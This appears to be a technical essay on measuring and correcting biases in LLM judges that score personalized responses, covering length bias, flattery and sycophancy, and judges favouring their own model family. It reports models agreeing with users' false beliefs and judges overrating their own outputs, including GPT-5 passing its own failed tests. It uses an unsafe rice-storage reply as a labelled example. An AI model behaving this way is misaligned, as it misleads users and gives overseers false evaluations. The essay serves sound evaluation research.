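*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates how much users' tastes differ by fitting a model of user choice to 115,396 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The model accounts for each response's accuracy, formatting and tone. When these are equal, a user with average tastes picks a response that is one standard deviation longer (on a logarithmic scale) 60% of the time. In log-odds, the average taste for length is 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across users. A user one standard deviation above the average would therefore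 pick the longer response 67% of the time, and a user two standard deviations below the average would pick it 45% of the time. About 9% of users prefer shorter responses.

The estimate of 9% depends on the assumption that tastes follow a bell curve. The model also treats every vote as if it came from a different person, so some of the spread may be one user wanting different lengths on different days. The average user's 60% also depends on the type of prompt, and rises to 66% for some. Saito and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4's preference for length followed a different curve for each of three writing prompts, and warned that this makes it hard to correct for length afterwards.

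A persona can also suggest a length preference that the user doesn't have. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) examined a dataset of preferred and rejected responses for different types of user. Preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, but for AI professors the preferred ones were clearly longer, perhaps because of an assumption that professors want every detail. A real professor who is short of time might prefer a shorter response.

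An invented example shows how a global correction affects users with different tastes. The nurse likes short answers, and a retired surveyor likes full explanations. The system writes responses one standard deviation shorter than the generic ones for her and one standard deviation longer for him. Length alone makes each of them prefer the personalized response 59.9% of the time (0.4 in log-odds).

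The judge accounts for both preferences but also has a bias of 0.3 towards any response one standard deviation longer. This lowers the nurse's result to 0.1 and raises the surveyor's to 0.7. The developer then fits a single length effect to verdicts for a large group of users. Nearly all of them resemble the surveyor, so the estimate is about 0.7, which combines their real preference (0.4) with the judge's bias (0.3).

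| | Nurse (shorter response) | Surveyor (longer response) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own choices | 0.4, or 59.9% | 0.4, or 59.9% |
| Judge with the persona | 0.1, or 52.5% | 0.7, or 66.8% |
| After removing the global length effect of 0.7 | 0.8, or 69.0% | 0.0, or 50.0% |
| After removing only the judge's bias of 0.3 | 0.4, or 59.9% | 0.4, or 59.9% |

The global correction erases the surveyor's gain and overstates the nurse's. Because most users resemble the surveyor, the average also falls to about 50%, and the developer would conclude that the system doesn't help its users. The last row gives the right answer for both users, but the developer needs a way to estimate the 0.3.

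### Removing only the judge's own preference

One remedy is to estimate the length effect from verdicts the judge makes without the persona. Any preference for length in those verdicts can't be a response to the user's taste. The mismatched-persona control, which scores a response against another user's persona, uses a similar idea.

1. Write padded versions of some generic responses, with different amounts of filler. Natural pairs won't do, because their longer responses often contain more information.
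2. Have the judge compare each padded response with its original, in both orders and without a persona. Fit a regression with only a length term to these verdicts. Its coefficient, φ₀, is the judge's own preference for length.
3. Have the judge compare the real personalized and generic responses with the persona in the prompt, and give the probability that the user would prefer the personalized one.
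4. Convert each probability to log-odds, subtract φ₀ · tanh(d / s) with the same s as in step 2, and convert the result back to a probability. The average of these is the corrected win rate.

If the judge returns only a winner, the developer can fit the with-persona regression separately for users who want short answers, users who want detail and users with no stated preference. To correct for length, the developer then subtracts φ₀ from each group's length coefficient instead of setting the coefficient to zero.

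The correction assumes that the judge favors length equally with and without a persona, which could easily be false. The line "Likes short answers" might override the bias altogether. The judge would then report the nurse's true 0.4, and the correction would raise it to 0.7, or 66.8%. To check, the developer can repeat the padding test with personas, some that mention length and some that don't. If φ₀ changes, each group of users needs its own value.

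Subtracting φ₀ also assumes that users don't share the judge's preference for padding. If most people slightly prefer the padded versions too, part of φ₀ correctly predicts their taste, and the developer should subtract only the excess. This is possible, since Fradkin and colleagues found an average preference for longer responses. But those responses probably also contained more information, so the finding isn't direct evidence that people like filler. Having real users rate about fifty padded pairs would give a rough answer.

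This procedure extends the logic of the length-controlled win rate and does not come from a published experiment, so a developer should check against some users' verdicts that it brings the judge's scores closer to those verdicts.

### Setting a length budget

A developer can also prevent the problem by making the two responses similar in length before the judge compares them, as Kelley and Riedl required for generic and personalized responses.

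Models often miss a length requested in the prompt. When Zarei and colleagues requested summaries of a set length from four models, the share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 60% for GPT-OSS-120b to 7% for GLM-4.5-Air. They therefore used Divide-Verify-Refine, in which a program counts the words, sends the model the difference from the target and requests another draft until the length is right. Only 4 of 800 summaries still missed the target after 100 attempts.

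With the budget in place, the longer summary won about 57% of decided comparisons, down from about 74%. The remaining preference is puzzling, because winners were now only about one word longer than losers on average. The verdicts were still unreliable. Zarei and colleagues used these length-controlled summaries when they found high rates of reversal after swapping the order, which suggests that judges rely on position when little else separates two texts.

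The study had no human labels, so it can't show how much of the original 74% was bias. Some of the longer summaries may have been better, and a strict budget would remove that advantage too.

If every user had the same length budget, the system could not write briefly for a nurse who likes short answers and at length for a surveyor who likes long ones. The developer can instead set a budget for each user and apply it to both the generic and the personalized response. Both responses are then a length the user likes, so comparing them shows whether the rest of the adaptation helps. The comparison gives the system no credit for choosing the right length, so the developer has to measure that separately.

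### Calibrating the judge on human verdicts

The last option is to let human verdicts determine how much length should count. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, a method that adjusts the judge's probabilities afterward. The judge outputs its confidence that the first response is better. A second model takes this confidence and a numerical summary of how the two responses differ, and learns from human choices when the judge is too confident or not confident enough.

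The probabilities should be right within every group of comparisons as well as on average. For example, when the first response is longer and the judge is 80% confident that it is better, people should choose it about 80% of the time. If they choose it only 65% of the time, CaLLM learns to lower the judge's confidence in such cases.

The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons. It reduced the error related to length by a median of about 60%, while none of the other methods, which included the regression from AlpacaEval, reduced it by more than about 22%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the regression, which removes the effect of length whether or not people share the judge's preference, whereas CaLLM keeps as much of the effect as the human labels support.

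CaLLM worked even without information about which response was longer. Adding this information cut the remaining length error by another 32% on average. The adjusted verdicts also matched human choices more often, by 4.6 percentage points on average.

CaLLM needs many labels. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge, the remaining length error was 6.3% on the largest dataset and 14.4% on the smallest, although some of that difference is probably noise from the small sample. CaLLM also works only for comparisons between two responses, and it corrects patterns in the errors without showing that length caused them.

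None of the five datasets contains personas, so it is unknown how well CaLLM would handle differences between users. In principle, a developer could add the user's stated length preference to CaLLM's input, and it could then learn that extra words count against a response for the nurse and in its favour for the surveyor. This would only work with verdicts from real users of both kinds. If the labels came from people who had read the persona, CaLLM would learn those people's assumptions about what nurses and surveyors like.

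A developer who has too few labels for calibration can still report the personalization gain both with responses at their natural length and with both responses held to the user's length limit. If the gain is 0.8 points at natural length and 0.7 at equal length (invented figures), length makes little difference to the conclusion. If it drops to 0.1 at equal length, nearly all of the gain depends on length, and the developer should ask some users whether they prefer the natural versions before claiming that personalization helped.

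## Testing whether the judge rewards flattery and polish

A judge may mistake a response that sounds pleasant or professional for one that suits the user. Two responses can differ in these qualities even when they give the same advice at the same length. Researchers often discuss several such qualities together as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. But a persona can legitimately call for some of them, so a developer should test each one separately.

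Suppose the nurse writes that she leaves cooked rice out overnight and has never been ill, then asks how best to store it. Leaving rice out overnight is unsafe, and a plain response would be "Cool the rice within an hour and keep it in the fridge." The table shows four invented changes to that response.

| Feature | Changed response | What a persona can call for |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "You clearly know your way around a kitchen. Cool the rice within an hour and keep it in the fridge." | Encouragement, if the user likes it and the praise is true |
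| Agreement | "You're right, rice is fine left out overnight." | Agreement about tastes and goals, but not about facts |
| Warm tone | "Hope the shift wasn't too rough! Cool the rice within an hour and keep it in the fridge." | A warm or a neutral tone, whichever the user prefers |
| Polish | "Rice storage: 1. Cool within one hour. 2. Refrigerate." | Lists, or technical terms for a specialist, but not more confidence than the evidence supports |

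Only the agreeing response changes the advice, and it could make her ill. The other three are matters of taste.

### How judges and people rate each feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Any rewrite also makes small accidental changes, and this method gives both responses a similar share of them.

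Each feature had 100 pairs. The questions for the sycophancy pairs all expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Three people compared each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models compared the same pairs, all without personas.

The LLM judges chose the sycophantic response about 75 to 85% of the time, and people chose it about 50% of the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the human figure is about 10 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

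People also disagreed with one another about these pairs. The paper's agreement measure scores a pair 100% if all three people chose the same response and about 67% if they split two to one. The sycophancy pairs averaged 74.1%, and random choices would average 75%. Either most people saw little difference between the responses or their tastes differed. If tastes differed, a persona judge should favour the sycophantic response for only some users, and a judge that nearly always favours it will be wrong about many of them.

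Larger datasets also suggest that people only weakly prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a model grade how much responses agreed with the user in three datasets of human choices. When one response in a pair agreed more than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in the third. In many of these cases the user was right, so agreeing was correct.

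Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the response more agreeable, which could involve validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language. Their example also praises the user's "insightful question". Because the rewrites mixed praise, agreement and warmth, the result for LLM judges does not show which of these affected them. A developer who wants to know has to test each one separately.

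The reward models had different biases. The table shows how often they and the human majority chose the response with each feature, and how retraining changed the share of pairs on which the two disagreed.

| Feature added | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Change in disagreement after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | +4.7 points |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | −22.7 points |
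| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −3.4 points |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −17.0 points |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | +3.8 points |

People liked lists as much as the reward models did but usually disliked unnecessary jargon, so "polish" is too broad for a single test. The structure result needs some caution because the paper's printed prompt for removing structure instructs GPT-4o to remove agreeable language instead, probably because of a copying error.

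To retrain the reward models, the researchers took pairs from the models' training data in which neither response had the feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the response that people had rejected, then trained the models to keep preferring the other one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no loss on a general benchmark.

On sycophancy, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The rise is well within the margin of error, but it has a plausible explanation. The reward models already chose sycophantic responses less often than people did, and retraining pushed them further in that direction. The LLM judges chose sycophantic responses more often than people did, but the researchers did not retrain them, so it is unknown whether retraining would correct a judge. A developer should check whether a judge chooses sycophantic responses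 too often or too rarely before trying to correct it.

### Personalized responses flatter more

A judge's bias toward flattery matters most if personalized responses flatter more than generic ones, and the March 2026 study by Kelley and Riedl suggests they often do. Nine models answered questions with and without a randomly chosen persona, and GPT-4o-mini judged which response in each pair had more of a given quality. The table shows how often it picked the personalized response, so 50% means the persona made no difference.

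| Setting | Emotional validation | Hedging and deference | Acceptance of the user's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
| Moral judgement of the user's behaviour | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% |

Personalized advice sounded more supportive but questioned the user's assumptions more often. In moral judgements, the persona had no consistent effect on whether the model accepted the user's framing or how much it blamed the user. In debates, where the model had taken a position and the user strongly agreed or disagreed, the personalized response was more open in 70.4% of pairs.

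Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalization makes a model more independent as an adviser and less independent as a debating partner. The evidence for the debating claim is weaker than it appears, because their judge prompt defines openness by features such as "might" and "perhaps", questions, and invitations to discuss. A model can therefore be rated as more open without changing its position. In ten-round debates with one model, a persona alone did not significantly increase how often the model switched sides. It switched more often when the opponent argued from detailed personal experience.

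These measurements also come from a judge. Kelley and Riedl rely on earlier evidence that LLM judges match people, which may not apply to sycophancy. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both gave sycophancy scores closer to human scores for GPT-5 Mini's responses than for Gemini's. A comparison between two systems could therefore depend partly on which judge measured their sycophancy.

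Bhattacharjee and colleagues have better support for their measurements. Their grader uses a label for the user's claim, such as valid, refuted or contested, and rates the response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It counts agreement as a fault only when the response should have challenged the claim. The grader matched the human majority on 275 of 299 responses, and experts' labels on 92.9% of 99 others.

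They used this grader to test 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using another person's profile made little difference, so the extra text was not the cause. The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, because the users were synthetic and the messages were designed to invite agreement. Still, a developer who personalizes a model like GPT-4o Mini should expect more inappropriate agreement than in its generic responses.

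### How much tone changes a rating

Tone alone may have little effect on some judges. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, changed surface features of answers to 4,500 questions and had judges rate them from 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 8B gave the original answers an average of 5.84. Making the sentiment "positive" raised the average by 0.17 points, and making it "negative" lowered it by 0.07.

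The positive version used more scholarly words, describing moss and trees as "taxonomically associated with a forest biome", and the negative version was sarcastic and gloomy. The result is evidence that this judge gives little credit for academic vocabulary and barely penalizes an unpleasant tone, at least for questions with a correct answer. The test did not cover flattery, whether as praise or agreement, and the judge had no persona.

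Claiming that a response was polished had a larger effect than its tone. When the researchers added a note that the response had been "carefully revised and professionally refined", the average score rose by 0.77 points. People who compared such responses with the originals rated their quality as practically the same.

The format probably also explains part of the contrast with the 75 to 85% in the sycophancy test, which used comparisons. A judge that gives flattering responses only 0.2 extra points in a rating might still choose them in most comparisons between otherwise equal responses. In Spohn and colleagues' experiment, a warm tone added 0.69 points to a persona-fit rating, which suggests that tone can matter more when the judge is scoring fit.

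### Warning the judge, or having it check itself

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests two remedies that need no training. The first is a warning in the judge's prompt that describes the bias. The second is self-critique, in which the judge gives a verdict, reasons about whether the bias influenced it, and decides again.

They tried both on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, with 500 questions for each of seven biases. Four of the biases concern tone or polish. In these tests, the wrong answer had the attractive feature, such as an invented citation, and the judge had to choose the right answer. The table gives the average accuracy of the three judges.

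| Feature of the wrong answer | Standard prompt | With a warning | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, encouraging language | 83.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| Invented citations and academic language | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Confident wording | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Professional formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

Self-critique improved accuracy for every judge on all four features, although many of the gains were small. The warning worked better than self-critique against invented citations but did not help with formatting. The judges did not also choose between unaltered versions of the same answers, so some of the remaining errors may be ordinary mistakes.

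Of the 106 citation cases that Claude got wrong with the standard prompt, self-critique corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. One case shows how self-critique can fail. A wrong answer cited a fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism, and the judge identified the fraud in its critique but still rated its verdict as unbiased because that answer addressed the question more directly. A persona judge could excuse flattery in the same way, by reasoning that a warm response is more relevant to the user.

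Yin and colleagues note that their new tests use factual questions and that the results may not apply to subjective judgements. To counter sentiment bias, they tell the judge to ignore emotional tone altogether, which would be wrong when the persona describes a user who wants encouragement. A better warning might be, "Give credit for praise, warmth or formatting only if the persona suggests that this user wants it." Nobody has tested this wording, so a developer should measure the judge's preferences with and without it.

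### Rewriting one feature at a time

To apply Bharadwaj and colleagues' method to persona fit, researchers need to add a persona to the judge's prompt and collect verdicts from the people the personas describe.

1. Collect about 100 prompts from real users and write a response to each.
2. Have a model rewrite each response to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. The instruction should rule out the other features, for example "Add one sentence of praise. Do not agree with any claim, change the advice or change the tone."
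3. Ask someone to check that the two rewrites differ in that feature alone. Where the feature adds words, add neutral words to the other version so that length can't decide the verdict.
4. Have the judge compare each pair in both orders, first without the persona and then with it.
5. Have the users compare the same pairs without knowing which version has the feature.

The next table shows invented results, as the share of pairs in which the version with the feature won.

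| Feature added | Judge, no persona | Judge, with persona | Users | Judge with persona minus users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 74% | 72% | 46% | +26 points |
| Warm tone | 66% | 70% | 67% | +3 points |
| Numbered list | 81% | 79% | 76% | +3 points |
| Confident wording | 70% | 71% | 52% | +19 points |

The judge favours all four features, but users also prefer warmth and lists. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the last column is about 13 points, so only the results for praise and confident wording are large enough to be evidence of bias.

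These averages could hide that a judge picks the response with praise 72% of the time both for users who want encouragement and for users who want blunt answers. As with length, the developer should therefore report results separately for users who want the feature, users who dislike it and users whose personas don't mention it.

### Personas that state an opinion

The test above changes only the response, but whether a response agrees with the user also depends on the persona. If a persona contains the line "Believes microwaves destroy the nutrients in food", a response that tells the user to avoid microwaves matches the persona better than a correct one does. A judge scoring fit could count that match in the response's favor. A test that leaves out the persona can't detect this problem, because the judge has no user belief to compare the response with.

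User ratings are not conclusive either, because this user may well prefer to hear that she is right. As with safety advice, the judgment of someone who knows the subject is the better standard here.

A developer can test whether a judge rewards flattery by adapting an older benchmark used in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). Each item contains a short first-person biography with an opinion, a question about that opinion and two possible answers. In the paper, three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, sided with the user 92 to 94% of the time. The developer can turn the two answers into full responses and ask the judge which one suits the user.

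Each item needs three versions of the persona: one with the opinion, one with the opposite opinion and one with neither. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether the judge is responding to the persona or already favours that side. In an invented example, the judge chooses the correct response 94% of the time when the persona has no opinion, 96% when the persona's belief is true and 61% when it is false. The false belief lowers accuracy by 33 points compared with no opinion, which means the judge is treating agreement with the user as fit to the persona.

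The right result depends on the kind of opinion:

- **Tastes.** If the persona says that the user dislikes musicals, the verdict on a film recommendation should follow the persona.
- **Facts.** The judge should prefer the correct response whatever the persona says. It can still give credit for a correction that takes the user's belief into account, such as an explanation of why microwaving preserves nutrients.
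- **Contested questions.** *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) argues that in political discussions a model should recognize the user's views but also offer other perspectives when appropriate. The test therefore needs a third response that does this, to see whether the judge prefers it to one that simply repeats the user's view.

Varying how the user expresses the opinion also helps. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models without any profile agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. A judge might make the same distinction. *OP-Bench* includes another useful case, in which the user refers to a memory the system does not have. A judge should not reward a response for confirming that memory.

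The scoring instructions can also cause the problem. Wang and colleagues have a judge check whether a personalized response shifts towards the user's stated preference compared with the generic one. This is a good way to look for agreement, but their scale gives the worst score both to a heavily skewed response and to one that explicitly mentions the preference. A response that names the user's view and then corrects it could therefore count as sycophantic.

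Instructions can also err by rewarding flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for desirable values. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views" and penalized those that challenged the user's position. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was wrong about the facts.

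The researchers then trained a small model on each of 20 such rubrics and on a rubric for the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement was higher with the original rubric in all 20 pairs, by 2.95 percentage points on average and by 5.98 for supportiveness. They chose these values because they expected an effect, and 20 random values gave results in both directions. But a persona that says "wants a supportive assistant" could easily lead a model to write the supportiveness rubric. A developer who lets a model write persona-fit criteria should look for criteria that reward agreement and limit those criteria to matters of taste.

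## Testing whether the judge favours its own model family

Developers often use the same model, or two models from one series, to write responses and to judge them. If the judge gives those responses high scores, it may be showing self-preference, which means scoring its own outputs too highly, or family preference, which means doing the same for other models in its series. The responses may also be better than those from other models.

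This matters most when a developer compares systems built on different models. If one system writes the nurse's recipes with a Claude model, another uses a GPT model, and the judge is also a GPT model, the developer could mistake the judge's bias toward GPT's writing style for a better fit to the nurse.

### When a judge is right to prefer its own outputs

In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B compared its own responses to 500 general prompts with those of Llama 3.1 70B and chose its own 52.3% of the time. Llama, judging the same pairs, chose Qwen's responses 50.0% of the time, which makes Qwen look slightly biased. But a vote of three unrelated models chose Qwen's responses 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen chose its own too rarely. Whether Qwen appears to favour itself therefore depends on which judges it is compared with, though the gaps are small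 enough to be chance.

In their notation, the probability that a judge picks its own response is logistic(δ + b), where δ is the true difference in quality and b is the judge's bias. The win rate depends only on the sum, so a model that writes well and judges fairly can have the same win rate as a mediocre writer that favours its own responses. To separate δ from b, a researcher needs an assessment of the same responses from another source.

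### Comparing judges on the same candidate

A judge's verdicts can be compared with those of judges from other families. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 general prompts. A judge from each family then compared the answers for all six pairs of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own outputs, so the study measures family preference rather than self-preference.

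A response that won in both orders scored 1, one that lost in both scored 0, and a split scored 0.5. The average score that judge j gave candidate family c is its support, P(j, c), which has four parts:

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall average, a_j is how generous the judge is in general, b_c is the candidate's strength across all judges, and γ_jc is the extra support this judge gives this candidate. By definition, the b terms sum to zero, and so do the γ terms in every row and column. Because one response's gain in a comparison is the other's loss, each judge's support averages 0.5 over the four candidates, so μ is 0.5 and a_j is zero.

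The obvious way to measure bias is to stay within one judge's row and subtract its average support for the other three families from its support for its own family, f. Since each row sums to 2, the other three average (2 − P(f, f)) / 3, and the difference is:

P(f, f) − (2 − P(f, f)) / 3 = 4/3 × (P(f, f) − 0.5) = 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)

The result contains b_f, the family's strength. A family that writes good responses will therefore seem to have a biased judge.

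The corrected estimator stays within one candidate's column. It takes the support that family f gets from its own judge and subtracts the average support it gets from the other three judges. All four judges assess the same candidate, so b_f cancels. The γ terms in the column sum to zero, so the other three average −γ_ff / 3, and the difference is:

γ_ff − (−γ_ff / 3) = 4/3 × γ_ff

Awuni and colleagues call this difference the same-family lift. The next table shows it beside the within-row difference, calculated with the first formula.

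| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Within-row difference | Same-family lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

The correction changes the result for Yi, whose responses were the weakest of the four families. Yi's judge rated them as about average, giving them 0.497 and the other families an average of (2 − 0.497) / 3 = 0.501. The within-row difference is therefore −0.004, which makes the judge look fair. But the other three judges gave Yi's responses only 0.421, so the lift is 0.497 − 0.421 = 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points.

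Qwen, by contrast, wrote the strongest responses, and their quality accounted for more than half of its apparent 16-point bias. After the correction for quality, Qwen and Yi have the same lift. All four lifts, from 3.4 to 8.4 points, are larger than chance would explain.

A judge's lift is measured relative to the other judges, which have preferences of their own. When the Qwen judge gives extra wins to Qwen, it takes them from the other families, including Llama. If every judge that favours its own family takes the extra wins equally from the other three, an unbiased Llama judge would still show a lift of about 2 points. The other judges' preferences could therefore account for most of Llama's 3.4-point lift.

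The correction also can't rule out that a judge detects real merits in its family's responses that other judges miss. To check this, two annotators agreed on a verdict for 248 of the pairs without knowing which model wrote each response. Adding their verdicts to a regression left the same-family effect almost unchanged (0.370 log-odds before, 0.382 after). The annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48), so they may have missed small differences in quality.

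These judges date from 2024 and had severe position bias. Swapping the order of the responses reversed 55.4% of their verdicts. Each reversal counted as a tie, which hides any family preference in that pair. On the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. Those pairs are not a random sample, so 21.1 is not a better estimate, but a judge with less position bias could well show a larger lift.

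### Familiar text

Judges may favour text they can easily predict. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each response. On average, judges assigned each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability when the text came from their own model family. Adding this measure to the regression cut the same-family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

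That does not mean familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can shift the coefficients for technical reasons. A shared standard for what a good answer contains could also make a family's text both easier to predict and more likely to score higher.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives more direct evidence that style contributes to this bias. They had another model rewrite both responses in each pair in the same "attractive" style. Before the rewrite, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own responses by 18.7 points more than the vote of unrelated models did. Afterwards, the gap was 7.2 points. For the 70B version, it fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points. This remedy is poorly suited to scoring persona fit, because a uniform rewrite would erase any tone the system had adapted to the user.

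### Newer judges and human scores

*Who Judges Matters* tested no proprietary models, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* applied the same logic to eight recent ones, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. This gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

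Measuring bias by win rates would have led to a quite different conclusion. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the panel as a whole also ranked them first, and Claude's bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above 30.2% of competing answers, but still placed them 0.73 places too high.

Hiding the writers' names did not reduce the bias on 200 questions, where it was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt also made little difference. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from outside the family did, but that average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it is not separate evidence of family preference. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so some of the bias could turn out to be good judgement.

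Human scores can replace the outside judges. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of nine models' responses to 596 prompts, with three trained annotators per response. They then fitted a regression in which a judge's score depends on the human score, the judge's strictness, and two added amounts, one for the judge's own responses and one for those of sibling models. If a judge consistently rates its own responses higher than others that people rate equally, the regression attributes the difference to self-preference.

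GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both overrated their own responses, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own responses, especially on faithfulness to the source. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where nearly every model averaged between 0.90 and 1.00, but about as large as the gap between some of the models. The human ratings were noisy (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28), and the regression would count as bias any real quality difference that the human raters missed.

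Family preference also appears in yes-or-no verdicts. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to both write and judge responses. It found that judges were modestly less likely to call their own family's responses unacceptable, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each writer's failure rate.

### Excusing a mistake or failing to see it

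Some studies look only at cases where the judge's own response is worse, since choosing it is then clearly an error. But the judge may have written a bad response because it did not understand the question, and then it will also struggle to recognize the better answer. Its choice would then be close to random, whoever wrote the responses.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference by replacing the judge's own bad response with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge is just making errors, it should vote for the substitute as often as for its own response. Across 37,448 comparisons, such errors accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

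Without the control, a small judge's guessing can look like self-preference. By the measure used in *Beyond the Surface*, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a large self-preference of 41.7 points. In the newer test, it gave its own worse responses 49.8% of the vote on the same kind of prompt, but it gave the substitutes slightly more, so it was guessing. Qwen2.5-32B gave its own worse responses only 22.3%, but 11.9 points of that remained after the control. A stronger judge is therefore less likely to guess, but not necessarily less likely to favour itself.

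The 10.4% is an average, so a developer can't rely on it for any one judge. Gemma 2 9B kept 22.9 points on general instructions, while GPT-3.5 preferred the substitutes on news summaries. If some substitutes came from the judge's own family, the control would also have removed part of any family preference.

Rubrics might leave less room for favouritism than overall ratings. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can verify. They measured how often each of 12 judges passed a criterion that the response had failed, and divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were close to 1. On coding tasks, six judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion in their own outputs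 than in those of unrelated models.

GPT-5 was the extreme case. As a judge, it marked 38% of its own failed coding tests as passes, but only about 2% of other models' failures, a ratio of 20. Part of the gap arises because stronger models make subtler mistakes. But when Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and a model of similar ability had failed, the ratio was still between 5 and 12.

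Another test used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of which require judgement. Compared with a majority vote of five judges, after adjusting for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B overrated its own responses by nearly 11 points out of 100 and GPT-5 overrated its own by 4.6. Two Llama judges scored their own outputs more harshly than others'. Rubrics are still worth using because they reduced self-preference compared with side-by-side comparisons, but they do not remove it.

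### One model in several roles

None of these tests gave the judge a persona. They used general instructions, summaries, code and medical questions, so applying their results to persona-fit scoring is an extrapolation. The bias could be stronger for persona fit, which is largely a matter of judgement. In the HealthBench data, self-preference was strongest for criteria about communication, although that estimate is imprecise. The bias could also be weaker, because a persona gives the judge specific facts to check.

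Self-preference is harder to test for in persona-fit scoring because a model often writes the persona too. Suppose a model reads the nurse's old conversations and infers that she "values gentle encouragement". A second copy writes her an encouraging response, and a third judges how well it fits. All three make the same assumption about what a tired nurse wants, so they would agree even if she finds encouragement irritating. The column comparison can't detect this, because a judge from another family would read the same persona and approve the same response.

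Research on personalization contains several such overlaps:

- **The judge also trained the system.** Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, adapt small models to simulated personas. For radiology summaries, one Qwen model plays the persona, supplies 100 choices to tune a Qwen-based system, and then judges the result. The tuned system won 91.7% of decided comparisons against an equal blend of the same components. Family preference should largely cancel, because both sides share a base model, but the result shows only that the system learned this Qwen model's idea of the persona. On a story-writing task, the system still did better with gpt-oss-20b as the judge.
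- **The judge also described the users.** Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o to play the users and also to summarize some users' histories for one of the four systems. That could favour the system with the summaries, though probably not by enough to change the ranking, which broadly matched the real users'.
- **One family built the test.** Liu and colleagues relied on Claude to construct their benchmark of good and faulty personalization, and they acknowledge that they can't exclude family effects.

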